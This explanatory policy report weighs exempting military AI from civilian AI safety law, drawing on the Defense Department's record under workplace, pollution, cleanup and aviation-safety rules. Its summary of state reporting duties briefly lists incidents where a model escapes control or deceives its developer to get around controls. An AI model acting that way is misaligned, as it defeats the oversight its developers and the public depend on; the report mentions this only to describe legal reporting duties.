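# Should military and intelligence uses of AI be exempt from civilian safety and disclosure law? Evidence from the US Defense Department's record on workplace and environmental safety

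## What would it mean to exempt military AI from civilian safety law?

Civilian AI safety laws place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. A military exemption is any provision that lifts some or all of those duties when an armed force or an intelligence agency uses the model. Such provisions already exist. All three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from the risks they cover, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

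Americans have already had a version of this argument about factories, shipyards and drinking water. Since the 1970s federal law has set rules for workplace safety and pollution, and the Defense Department has policed much of its own compliance. (The department also uses the name Department of War, which in October 2026 still rested on an executive order, not a statute, as EconoTimes reported in *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.) How far the department operates outside the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the two main civilian regulators in these fields, depends on the statute, so the common claim that it does is only partly true.

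### What a national-security AI deployment looks like

A national-security AI deployment is any AI system that a military or intelligence agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses for the agency's own work. Much of that work is office work, though the phrase suggests weapons.

GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal for staff, is the plainest example. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million were using it almost every day, according to a senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The same official said roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. Most of what staff do with the portal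 is probably paperwork. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, who described the vast majority of military work as unclassified and much of it as routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. A mistake in this work is likely to mean a bad contract clause or a misread regulation, the kind of error that hospitals and insurers also have to catch.

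Officers use the Maven Smart System, software supplied by the data company Palantir, to choose what to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the steps. Computer-vision models scan live video from drones and satellites and put a yellow box around each possible target. An officer selects one. The software then compares the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer chooses among them and orders the strike from the same screen. Analysts also have a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, which they can question in plain English and use to look for patterns across thousands of detections and to develop courses of action.

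In the department's public demonstrations a person still gives the order, but the pace has increased. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the AI system Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, and the department is extending it to supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Exempting Maven by name would therefore be awkward, because the exemption would cover budgeting as well as strikes.

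The third example is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search, rather than only answering questions. In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan its intelligence and operational systems, many of them classified, and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and officials promised rigorous testing and oversight. But Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official with no direct part in the program expected governing all the agents now appearing across the department to be nearly impossible.

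Much of this runs on models that civilians also use. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their most advanced AI on the department's classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Maven's users had relied on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, until a contract dispute over limits on its use. An under secretary told reporters that by September they were using ChatGPT and Grok, and that about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other vendors (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

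Unlike the public versions, the military ones run in closed environments, and the companies tune some of them for government work. But a flaw in the underlying model would probably appear in the military version too, and a thief who copied the model from a military server might well have most of the civilian product. The Atlantic Council paper *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* reaches a similar conclusion about the law, that the boundary of a military exemption is porous at best when one technology serves both markets.

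### What civilian law requires of developers

The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Training adjusts a model's weights, the vast set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

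Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do to lower the risk, how they protect unreleased weights and how they would respond to an emergency. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

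Developers must also report what the statutes call critical safety incidents with frontier models to a government office. The term covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event arose from the company's internal use of the model. In Illinois, the ordinary deadline is 72 hours.

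Outside audits are the least common of the duties. Illinois is the only state that requires them, every year starting in 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require similar yearly audits of large developers nationwide. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

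### Four kinds of exemption

Someone who proposes to exempt military AI from laws like these could mean any of four things.

An **exemption from the rule** removes the safety requirement itself. For example, a fire engine on its way to a fire may drive through a red light. With this kind of exemption for AI, a company would need no safety framework for a model it built for the military.

Under an **exemption from outside enforcement**, an organization must still meet the requirement, but no outside body can compel it to. A restaurant would have this exemption if it had to meet the hygiene code but only its own manager could close the kitchen. Military AI would have it if the department had a legal duty to test its models but no civilian agency could order it to withdraw one that failed. This exemption usually comes with self-regulation, in which an organization writes its own safety rules,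 inspects its own compliance and enforces the rules itself. Self-regulation can still be strict, just as some restaurant managers are stricter than a city inspector would be.

An **exemption from disclosure** leaves the safety requirement in place but allows hazards, violations or incidents to be withheld from the public or a regulator. A swimming pool with this exemption would still have to keep its water clean but would not have to tell swimmers about a failed test. The effect depends heavily on who is not told. Even under California's civilian law, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services but cannot be obtained through public-records requests. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a pending bill under which large AI contractors would report stolen model weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Those reports would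 inform the Pentagon as the customer but would not necessarily reach a civilian regulator or the public.

The last kind is an **exemption from liability**, under which injured people cannot recover damages in court. If a trampoline park's customers sign valid waivers, the park must still maintain its springs and inspectors can still visit, but a customer who breaks her leg pays her own medical bills. Similarly, a family that lost someone through a military model's error would have no claim, even if nobody disputed the cause. Civilian AI law also offers little help to injured people. The Illinois statute does not let them sue under it themselves, so they must rely on ordinary injury law.

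These exemptions can apply singly or in combination. A law could set a pollution limit for a military base and require it to publish its readings and pay its neighbors for damage, yet protect it from regulators' fines. Each exemption also carries different dangers. If no rule applies, perhaps nobody has looked for the hazard. If no outsider can order an organization to fix a hazard, it may stay in the organization's files for years, known to the responsible staff but not fixed. Secrecy keeps people from protecting themselves, for instance by drinking bottled water. It can also make a legal right to sue useless, because people who do not know what made them ill do not know whom to sue.

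In law, "exempt" can mean excused from a safety requirement, from inspection, or from public disclosure, which is one reason debates about military AI tend to make little progress. One side hears that a general must publish target lists, and the other hears that the Pentagon may run a dangerous model with no rules. A good reason to keep an incident out of the newspapers is not automatically a reason to keep it from an inspector with a security clearance, and it has little bearing on whether the safety requirement should exist.

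### Why the Defense Department's record is a fair place to look

The ideal evidence would compare AI systems under civilian safety law with exempt ones, but nobody can make that comparison yet. GenAI.mil is about a year old. California's first anonymized public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois audits come later.

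Workplace and environmental safety have decades of accident counts, contamination surveys, inspection reports and court rulings, which AI lacks. The same department is responsible for fuel tanks, firing ranges and Maven, under the same chain of command and classification rules. It also seems to approach oversight of AI much as it has approached oversight of safety. According to the Atlantic Council paper, the defense community has mostly stayed out of the civilian debate on AI and concentrated on "internally directed standards and processes".

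Defenders of military exemptions also make the same arguments about AI as about pollution law, that outsiders cannot safely see secret work and that a civilian agency should not be able to hold up an operation. In its dispute with Anthropic, the department took a related position, insisting that software it buys be available for "all lawful purposes" without the vendor's restrictions. The department's record on workplace and environmental safety shows what happened when the government accepted such arguments. Software differs from chemical pollution, which limits the comparison, but the record is a better guide than guesswork to how the department would behave.

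The lesson for military AI depends on which kind of exemption caused the harm, if any did. Exemptions may not be to blame, since military work is dangerous under any legal regime, and private companies with no exemption have also poisoned wells and kept quiet about it. If people were harmed mainly where no safety rule applied, then having a rule is what matters for AI. If the department broke existing rules while regulators watched without the power to intervene, another rule of the same type would probably change little. If the worst harm came from people finding out too late, the most important clause in any AI bill is the one that determines who is told about an incident and how soon.

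## Which safety and environmental laws bind the Defense Department?

Most safety and environmental laws bind the Defense Department, at least on paper. A civilian welder at a Navy shipyard works under the same OSHA standards as a welder at a private yard, and an Army base, like a chemical company, generally needs a permit to treat or dispose of hazardous waste. OSHA's rules don't cover people in uniform, weapons or combat operations. The EPA's rules mostly do apply to the department. In both fields, however, the department has considerable protection from outside enforcement.

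### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 excludes the federal government from its definition of an employer, so OSHA cannot fine a federal agency as it can a company. Section 19 of the act instead requires the head of each agency to maintain "an effective and comprehensive occupational safety and health program" consistent with OSHA's standards.

*Executive Order 12196*, issued by President Jimmy Carter in 1980, requires agency heads to comply with every OSHA standard unless the Secretary of Labor approves an alternative. When an employee reports an imminent danger, the agency must inspect within 24 hours, and it may not punish the employee for reporting. The order covers the whole executive branch "except military personnel and uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations".

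The order exempts uniquely military work, which OSHA defines in its regulations for federal agencies (29 CFR part 1960). This category includes the design of warships, military aircraft, missiles and tanks, as well as field maneuvers, naval and flight operations, associated research and testing, and emergency actions. The order still covers work that resembles private industry, such as construction, supply, medical care, office work, and the repair and overhaul of ships, aircraft and vehicles. A similar rule for military AI would treat GenAI.mil's paperwork as civilian and Maven's targeting as military.

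The exclusion for people, by contrast, depends on military status rather than the task. Suppose a contractor's employee, a civil servant and a sailor are stripping paint in the same shipyard. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* generally treats contractors on federal sites as private employers, so OSHA can fine the contractor if its employee has no respirator. The same standards cover the civil servant, but OSHA cannot fine the Navy for violating them. The sailor is not an "employee" under the regulations and depends on the Navy's own rules.

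The exemption for military personnel can block an inspection. In the late 1980s an OSHA officer went to the Coast Guard ship *Mackinaw* to follow up a complaint about asbestos in the engine room. The Coast Guard refused him entry, saying its people were military personnel. Shepich (1989), who ran OSHA's compliance programs, did not contest the refusal in *Policy Determination, U.S. Coast Guard; Military and Uniquely Military Exemptions*, and sent the regional offices a 1981 letter in which OSHA had already accepted the exemption for the Coast Guard's military personnel but kept its civilian staff covered. Nobody had argued that the engine room was uniquely military, and asbestos is just as dangerous on a merchant ship. The Coast Guard was then part of the Department of Transportation, but the same clause of Carter's order applies to the Defense Department.

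Even where OSHA has jurisdiction over an agency, it has little leverage. Its inspectors give private companies citations, usually with a fine, but they give federal agencies a Notice of Unsafe or Unhealthful Working Conditions, without a fine. If a base turns an inspector away, OSHA will not use a warrant or a subpoena, according to the manual. Its officials instead raise the matter with increasingly senior officials at the agency. Under Carter's order, the Secretary of Labor sends the president any disagreement that the two sides cannot settle.

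OSHA does inspect the department. Using OSHA's records, the labor federation AFL-CIO (2023) reports 269 inspections of the Defense Department in one year of the early 2020s and 160 in another, more than of any other federal agency in either year. Across all agencies, inspectors found 847 violations in one year and 636 in the other, and classed about two-thirds of them as serious. The pandemic had reduced fieldwork, but the department's inspection totals are still small for an employer of several hundred thousand civilians, and most of its workplaces probably go years without an OSHA inspection.

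The military's own policy is stricter than the law. Naval Safety Command's *Military unique designation* (2025), a notice issued in August, requires all Navy personnel, including those in uniform, to follow OSHA regulations. A command that wants an exception must explain why compliance is infeasible, how it manages the risk and how it informs the people affected. Only the head of the Naval Safety Command can approve the exception, called a military-unique designation. Just four operations in the Navy held one, all associated with shipyards.

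That number is striking given how much of its work the regulation would let the Navy exclude. It suggests that civilian safety standards rarely interfere with military work, or at least that few commands have persuaded the Navy's safety officials that they do. It does not measure how well ships and bases follow the standards. The Navy applies the standards to sailors under its own policy, which it could drop without asking Congress.

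Section 19 gives the Secretary of Labor access to agencies' accident records and reports unless an executive order keeps them secret for reasons of defense or foreign policy. Even then, the Secretary must receive any information that would not harm those interests. Congress thus partly exempted agencies from disclosure in 1970 without changing their safety duty.

Staff at intelligence agencies have weaker protection against reprisals for reporting hazards. OSHA's manual lists the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, all parts of the Defense Department, among the employers that the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover. If an employee at one of them complains to OSHA about such reprisals, OSHA sends the complaint back to the agency's own safety official.

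### Pollution and hazardous waste

Environmental law can be enforced against the Defense Department only where Congress has passed a statute waiving sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue or regulate a government without its consent. Courts read these waivers narrowly, and where the wording is ambiguous the government keeps its immunity. This matters most for the states, which do much of the daily enforcement of federal pollution law but have no power over a federal base without a waiver.

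Congress developed the waivers in response to a series of court rulings against the states. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted Army bases and other federal facilities to obtain state air pollution permits. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act required them to meet the state's emission limits but did not clearly require them to get its permits. Congress amended the act the next year. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act and section 313 of the Clean Water Act now subject federal facilities to federal, state and local requirements, including permits, to the same extent as anyone else. Section 6001 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main law on hazardous waste, does the same.

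Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from its uranium-processing plant at Fernald and sought fines for past violations. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that, under the Clean Water Act and RCRA, Congress had consented to coercive fines, which pressure a polluter to obey a court order, but not to punitive fines, which penalize past violations. A federal facility could therefore pollute illegally without being fined, as long as it stopped when a court ordered it to.

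Congress responded within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 amended RCRA to waive federal immunity from all civil fines, whether "punitive or coercive in nature", and confirmed that the EPA can issue administrative orders to other federal agencies. But it changed only the hazardous waste law. The Court's holding still governs the Clean Water Act, so a state that catches a base discharging waste into a river can get a court order but generally cannot fine the base for past discharges. The Justice Department concluded in 1997 that the Clean Air Act allows the EPA to fine federal agencies, but courts have disagreed about whether it allows states to do so.

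The 1992 act also required the EPA to decide, in consultation with the Defense Department, when ammunition becomes hazardous waste. Under the resulting rule, a shell that soldiers fire on a training range is generally not waste, because they are using it as intended, but an expired shell that they take out of storage to destroy is. So the Air Force, which wants to explode expired munitions on Guam, has had to apply to the island's environmental agency. A local nonprofit sued to challenge the plan. In October 2026, Supreme Court justices seemed reluctant to bar the nonprofit from suing while the application is pending, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*.

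### Old contamination

The main law for pollution already in the ground is Superfund, formally the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) of 1980. Section 120, which Congress added in 1986, binds federal agencies in the same way as private parties and makes them liable for cleanup costs. It also requires the EPA to keep a public list of potentially contaminated federal facilities.

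The Defense Department is the lead agency for its own Superfund cleanups. It investigates the contamination, draws up the options, hires the contractors and sets the schedule. Superfund gives most of its powers to the president, and in 1987 President Ronald Reagan divided them among agencies in Executive Order 12580. The EPA received the powers for most private sites, and the Secretary of Defense received them for contamination on or coming from the department's land.

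The EPA has strong authority over the Defense Department's cleanups only at the worst sites, those on its National Priorities List. There the department must sign an agreement with the EPA, which chooses the remedy if the two cannot agree. At other sites the department generally chooses the remedy itself, though state cleanup laws apply. Executive Order 12580 also bars the EPA from using its main Superfund power to order a cleanup by another federal agency unless the Attorney General agrees, a protection that private companies lack. Because the Justice Department has long held that one executive agency cannot sue another, the EPA has few options if the Defense Department refuses an order, as it sometimes has.

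### Presidential exemptions

Under section 6001 of RCRA, the president may exempt a federal waste facility from a requirement on finding that this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must make a new finding to extend it. A lack of money can justify an exemption only if the president asked Congress for the money and Congress did not provide it. Each January the president must report to Congress every exemption granted in the previous year, with the reasons.

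The Clean Air and Clean Water Acts have similar clauses. They also let the president exempt whole categories of uniquely military property, such as weapons and aircraft, by regulation, and require a review of the need every three years. Superfund's clause covers individual Defense and Energy Department sites. It also has a one-year limit and requires the president to notify Congress within 30 days.

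Presidents have rarely used these powers. Carter invoked several of them in 1980 to house Cuban and Haitian refugees at Fort Allen, an old military base in Puerto Rico. Since 1995 presidents have repeatedly exempted the Air Force site known as Area 51. Presidents would probably have granted more exemptions if the environmental laws seriously hampered military operations, although the department's influence over enforcement may also have reduced the need for formal exemptions.

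### Exemptions since 2025

Recent administrations' restraint in granting exemptions ended in 2025, and exemptions since then have mainly benefited civilian industries. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which limits toxic air pollutants such as mercury, has its own exemption clause. The president may exempt any plant, public or private, for up to two years if the technology to meet a standard "is not available" and the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used the clause before 2025.

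That year President Donald Trump used it to exempt more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of them. Companies applied by email, according to *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026), which draws on 3,000 pages of the correspondence. The exemptions cover about a third of coal-fired power plants, nearly half of the commercial sterilization industry and every coke oven, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. A proclamation in July 2026 raised the number of exempt chemical plants from 50 to 70.

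The administration argues that the military and the wider economy depend on heavy industry. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles* quotes its description of iron and steel production as "essential to supporting the United States' national infrastructure". That is reasonable for steel, but the clause also requires that the technology be unavailable, and the administration's case on that requirement looks weak. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer working on the lawsuits, notes that the EPA found in October 2025 that coke ovens would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges". Six weeks later the president determined that the technology did not exist in a commercially viable form. Some of the power plants and sterilizers had reported emissions data showing that they could already comply.

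This matters in law only if a court may review it. In a May 2026 brief defending the chemical-plant exemptions, the Department of Justice (2026) argued that the Clean Air Act bars review of the president's proclamation and that a court may not order relief against the president. If the courts agree, they will not stop a president who ignores the condition about technology.

The Endangered Species Act normally requires federal agencies to ensure that the projects they approve are not likely to jeopardize a protected species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, can grant an exemption after receiving a formal application and weighing the alternatives. But the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. No secretary had used this power until 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's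 *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it in March 2026 for the oil and gas industry in the Gulf of Mexico. The Endangered Species Committee voted unanimously 18 days after his letter. Its Federal Register order, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), covers all exploration, development and production under the federal offshore program for as long as those activities last. The committee concluded that the usual application requirements and standards do not apply once the secretary makes such a finding.

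According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026), Hegseth focused on lawsuits by environmental groups, which might lead a court to throw out the wildlife reviews behind the drilling and interrupt the oil supply. His reasoning had little to do with any military operation that the act was obstructing. He acknowledged that drilling did not face a halt at the time, but wanted to remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". Under the order, existing protections are to continue, such as steps to keep ships from hitting the rare Rice's whale, but the Harvard analysis notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce them under the act.

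On June 25, 2026, a federal court dismissed a challenge to the Gulf wildlife reviews because the exemption left the court nothing to decide, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Lawsuits against the exemption itself continue. Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* reported eight that spring. Here the government accepts that courts can review the decision to grant the exemption, but says only two federal appeals courts may do so.

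These episodes matter for AI because they show that a national-security clause can exempt activity far outside the military. Exemptions under RCRA's clause cover only federal facilities, expire after a year and require a public reason. The Endangered Species Act's clause has no such limits, and its first use covered an entire commercial industry indefinitely. An AI law with a similarly loose clause could exempt a developer's civilian products on the ground that the Pentagon needs the company to stay in business.

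The table sets out the position under each law, leaving aside the presidential exemptions in the pollution laws.

| Law | Kind of exemption | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| OSH Act: people in uniform, uniquely military work | From the rule, though the Navy applies OSHA standards by its own policy | The military itself |
| OSH Act: civilian staff | From most outside enforcement | OSHA inspects but cannot fine |
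| OSH Act: contractors | Generally none | OSHA, with fines |
| RCRA (hazardous waste) | None | EPA and states, with fines |
| Clean Air Act | Partly from outside enforcement, since courts disagree about state fines | EPA, with fines, and states |
| Clean Water Act | From fines for past violations | EPA and states, through orders and permits |
| Superfund (CERCLA) | Partly from outside enforcement | The department leads; EPA can choose the remedy at the worst sites |
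| Endangered Species Act | From the rule, if the Defense Secretary makes a national-security finding | Federal wildlife agencies and courts |

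## How well has the military protected people from its own accidents?

In every year from 2012 to 2022, more US troops died in accidents than from hostile action, according to New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024). Combat was fairly light for much of that period, so the comparison is weak evidence of how dangerous training is. Still, accidents are the danger the military can control most. It has long had written safety rules, reporting forms and unit safety officers, but it has often lacked the staff and data to make them work.

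### How the services grade and investigate accidents

The services call an accident a mishap and grade it from Class A, the most severe, to Class E. A Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent disability or more than $2.5 million in damage, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Army units must report all Class A to C mishaps and work-related Class D mishaps. Reporting a near miss is voluntary, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The NTSB is the independent agency that investigates civil aviation accidents.

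Because accident grades depend partly on repair costs, a hard landing that counts as Class C in an old helicopter could count as Class A in a new fighter. A service that buys more expensive aircraft can therefore have a rising Class A rate without becoming more dangerous.

After a serious mishap, a service usually runs two investigations. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent the next accident. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the statements to punish anyone. The statements are privileged, as are the investigators' recommendations and conclusions about the cause, so the service can withhold them all from courts, families and the public. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline, claims and public release, and doesn't promise witnesses confidentiality.

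There is a good case for this privilege. A mechanic who skipped a step is more likely to admit it if the admission cannot end his career, and other mechanics may have made the same mistake on many other aircraft. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements about injuries a pilot suffered while ejecting, even though the companies he was suing wanted them for their defense.

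Civil aviation also relies on confidentiality, but more to protect people who report hazards than to withhold information about the hazards. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, may not use them in enforcement. NASA removes the names and puts the reports in a public database. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings about the causes of crashes. The military's privilege covers the findings as well as the witnesses, so the family of someone killed in a crash may never learn what the safety investigators thought caused it.

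Safety findings aren't always shared easily within the department either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the services' safety centers disagreed with the Defense Secretary's office about reporting data on human error to it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Congress has since asked for limited access to the privileged material. The fiscal 2026 defense act directs the department's Joint Safety Council to give Congress summaries of three years of safety investigations, according to Particle News' *Pentagon data shows 55% rise in deadliest military flight mishaps since 2020*. Congress could learn about causes from summaries that don't expose witnesses, which suggests that the privilege could be narrower and still serve its purpose.

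### Aircraft and vehicles

Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety in 2018, after a series of crashes. From 2013 to 2018, more than 6,000 military aviation accidents killed 198 service members, destroyed 157 aircraft and cost $9.4 billion, according to *Military Aviation Is in a Tailspin*, by POGO, a group that monitors government waste. The commission told Congress that overall mishap rates in the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps were higher in those years than in 2007–2012, but mostly because of minor accidents, known as Class C mishaps. The number of minor accidents recorded depends most on how diligently people report them, so this increase is weaker evidence of growing danger than a similar rise in deaths would be.

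The commission blamed pilots' lack of flying time, poorly trained and overburdened maintenance crews, fatigue, and unreliable funding, none of which is a legal exemption. It also found the department's safety data badly deficient and proposed the Joint Safety Council to set common standards and analyze accidents across the services. FlightGlobal reported that Congress ordered the council's creation in 2022.

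The rate of Class A aviation mishaps, the most serious kind, then rose 55 percent between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, and the Marine Corps' rate nearly tripled, according to Pentagon data reported in PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*. The Army had 15 Class A flight mishaps in fiscal 2024, or 1.90 per 100,000 flight hours, its highest rate since 2007. Two of the aircraft involved in the Army's accidents that year were common civilian types, but nine of the mishaps involved the Apache attack helicopter.

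Military aviation accidents fell in 2025 from a six-year high in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. But the Navy and Marine Corps together had 14 Class A aviation mishaps in 2025, up from eight, Task & Purpose reported. These numbers are small enough that one bad month can look like a trend. In April 2026, the Defense Department disclosed that it had set up a task force on aviation mishaps that includes the Joint Safety Council.

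The Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, is a clearer case of failure to act. In December 2025 GAO reported that 28 serious or medium risks to the aircraft's systems remained unresolved, with a median age of about nine years. The program's staff had already identified and graded these risks, so secrecy had not kept the people responsible from knowing about them. Airlines can also leave known defects alone, but the FAA can order them to make repairs or stop flying. The FAA has no such power over the Osprey, which leaves the military to enforce its own rules, and it has been slow to do so.

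The Army and Marine Corps had 3,753 noncombat accidents with tactical vehicles, such as trucks and tanks, from fiscal 2010 through 2019, and 123 service members died, according to GAO's *Military Vehicles* (2021). Auditors found from the two services' records that inattentive drivers, poor supervision and gaps in training were among the most common causes. About 340 of the accidents were in Class A or B, the most serious classes, and most of those happened in the United States, in daylight, on roads or in parking lots.

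The Army and Marine Corps had measures to prevent vehicle accidents, but units did not always use them. A senior Marine Corps safety official told GAO that a unit's safety officer might have one hour a day for safety. Of Marines surveyed in 2019, 45 percent did not know that their unit had a safety officer, according to *Army and Marines Aren't Doing Enough to Prevent Deadly Vehicle Accidents* (2021).

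### Comparisons with civilian accident rates

How the Army's record compares with that of civilians depends heavily on which civilians one picks. Its rate of 1.90 looks terrible beside that of US airlines, which often go years without a fatal crash. It may not look bad beside that of private flying in the United States, which has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, since the Army's figure also includes expensive accidents in which nobody died. Both comparisons are also limited because Army crews fly low at night in night-vision goggles, which airline and private pilots don't normally do.

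Even a perfectly matched comparison would not isolate the effect of legal exemptions. Troops are younger than most civilian workers, use different equipment, and generally cannot sue the government over injuries in service. The services also differ greatly from one another, and the Navy's submarine force has a much better record than the units described here.

Comparisons with civilian employers are more useful where the work is the same. For example, soldiers driving trucks on public roads in daylight could reasonably be compared with a trucking company's drivers. A unit can also be judged against its own rules, because the military has already accepted them as compatible with its mission. If a unit breaks those rules because it has no time to follow them, secrecy and combat are poor excuses.

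### Lead on firing ranges

Civilian rules can be a poor measure of whether workers are safe. Firing a gun releases lead dust and fumes from the primer and bullet, which range instructors may breathe every working day. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether OSHA's civilian lead standard protected these workers. A council committee reviewed the medical evidence and the department's own measurements in *Potential Health Risks to DOD Firing-Range Personnel from Recurrent Lead Exposure* (2012).

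OSHA's 1978 standard limits lead in the air to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, averaged over eight hours, and is meant to keep workers' blood lead below 40 micrograms per deciliter. The committee found evidence of harm below that blood level, including effects on the nervous system, kidneys and blood pressure, and concluded that the standard was inadequate. It also found that lead levels in the air on military ranges had often exceeded even OSHA's limit, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

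The military was breaking a lead safety rule that was itself too weak. Stricter enforcement by OSHA would have helped the instructors on the worst firing ranges, but a range that fully complied could still have harmed its staff. The department later adopted a stricter blood-lead limit for its own workers, while OSHA did not formally ask for comments on lowering its limits until 2022. A law that only extended civilian AI rules to the military could have the same weakness, since nobody yet knows whether those rules are strict enough for civilians.

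### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on a training flight for the pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. Because the crash involved an airliner, the NTSB investigated and published its findings. If two Army helicopters had collided, the Army would have run the safety investigation and could have kept its conclusions privileged.

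The helicopter was following a charted route that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. At the route's ceiling of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a landing plane. The Black Hawk was higher, at about 278 feet. A controller pointed out the jet twice, and both times the instructor pilot said he had it in sight. The controller also told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction.

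The NTSB found fault with both the FAA and the Army. The FAA had designed the route, and its controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners in the dark. Of the NTSB's 50 recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army.

Public attention centered on an exemption from an FAA rule. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft near busy airports to use ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, altitude and speed at least once a second. It did not require ADS-B In, which lets pilots see the broadcasts of nearby aircraft. The FAA could authorize government aircraft to turn off ADS-B Out on a "sensitive government mission". The Defense Department considered the Black Hawk's route and landing sites sensitive, so the crew did not have to broadcast, even on a training flight.

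NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the exemption did not cause the crash. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. The missing receiver mattered more, because in the NTSB's simulation a suitable ADS-B In system would have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The jet's older warning system gave them about 20 seconds and did not show where the helicopter was.

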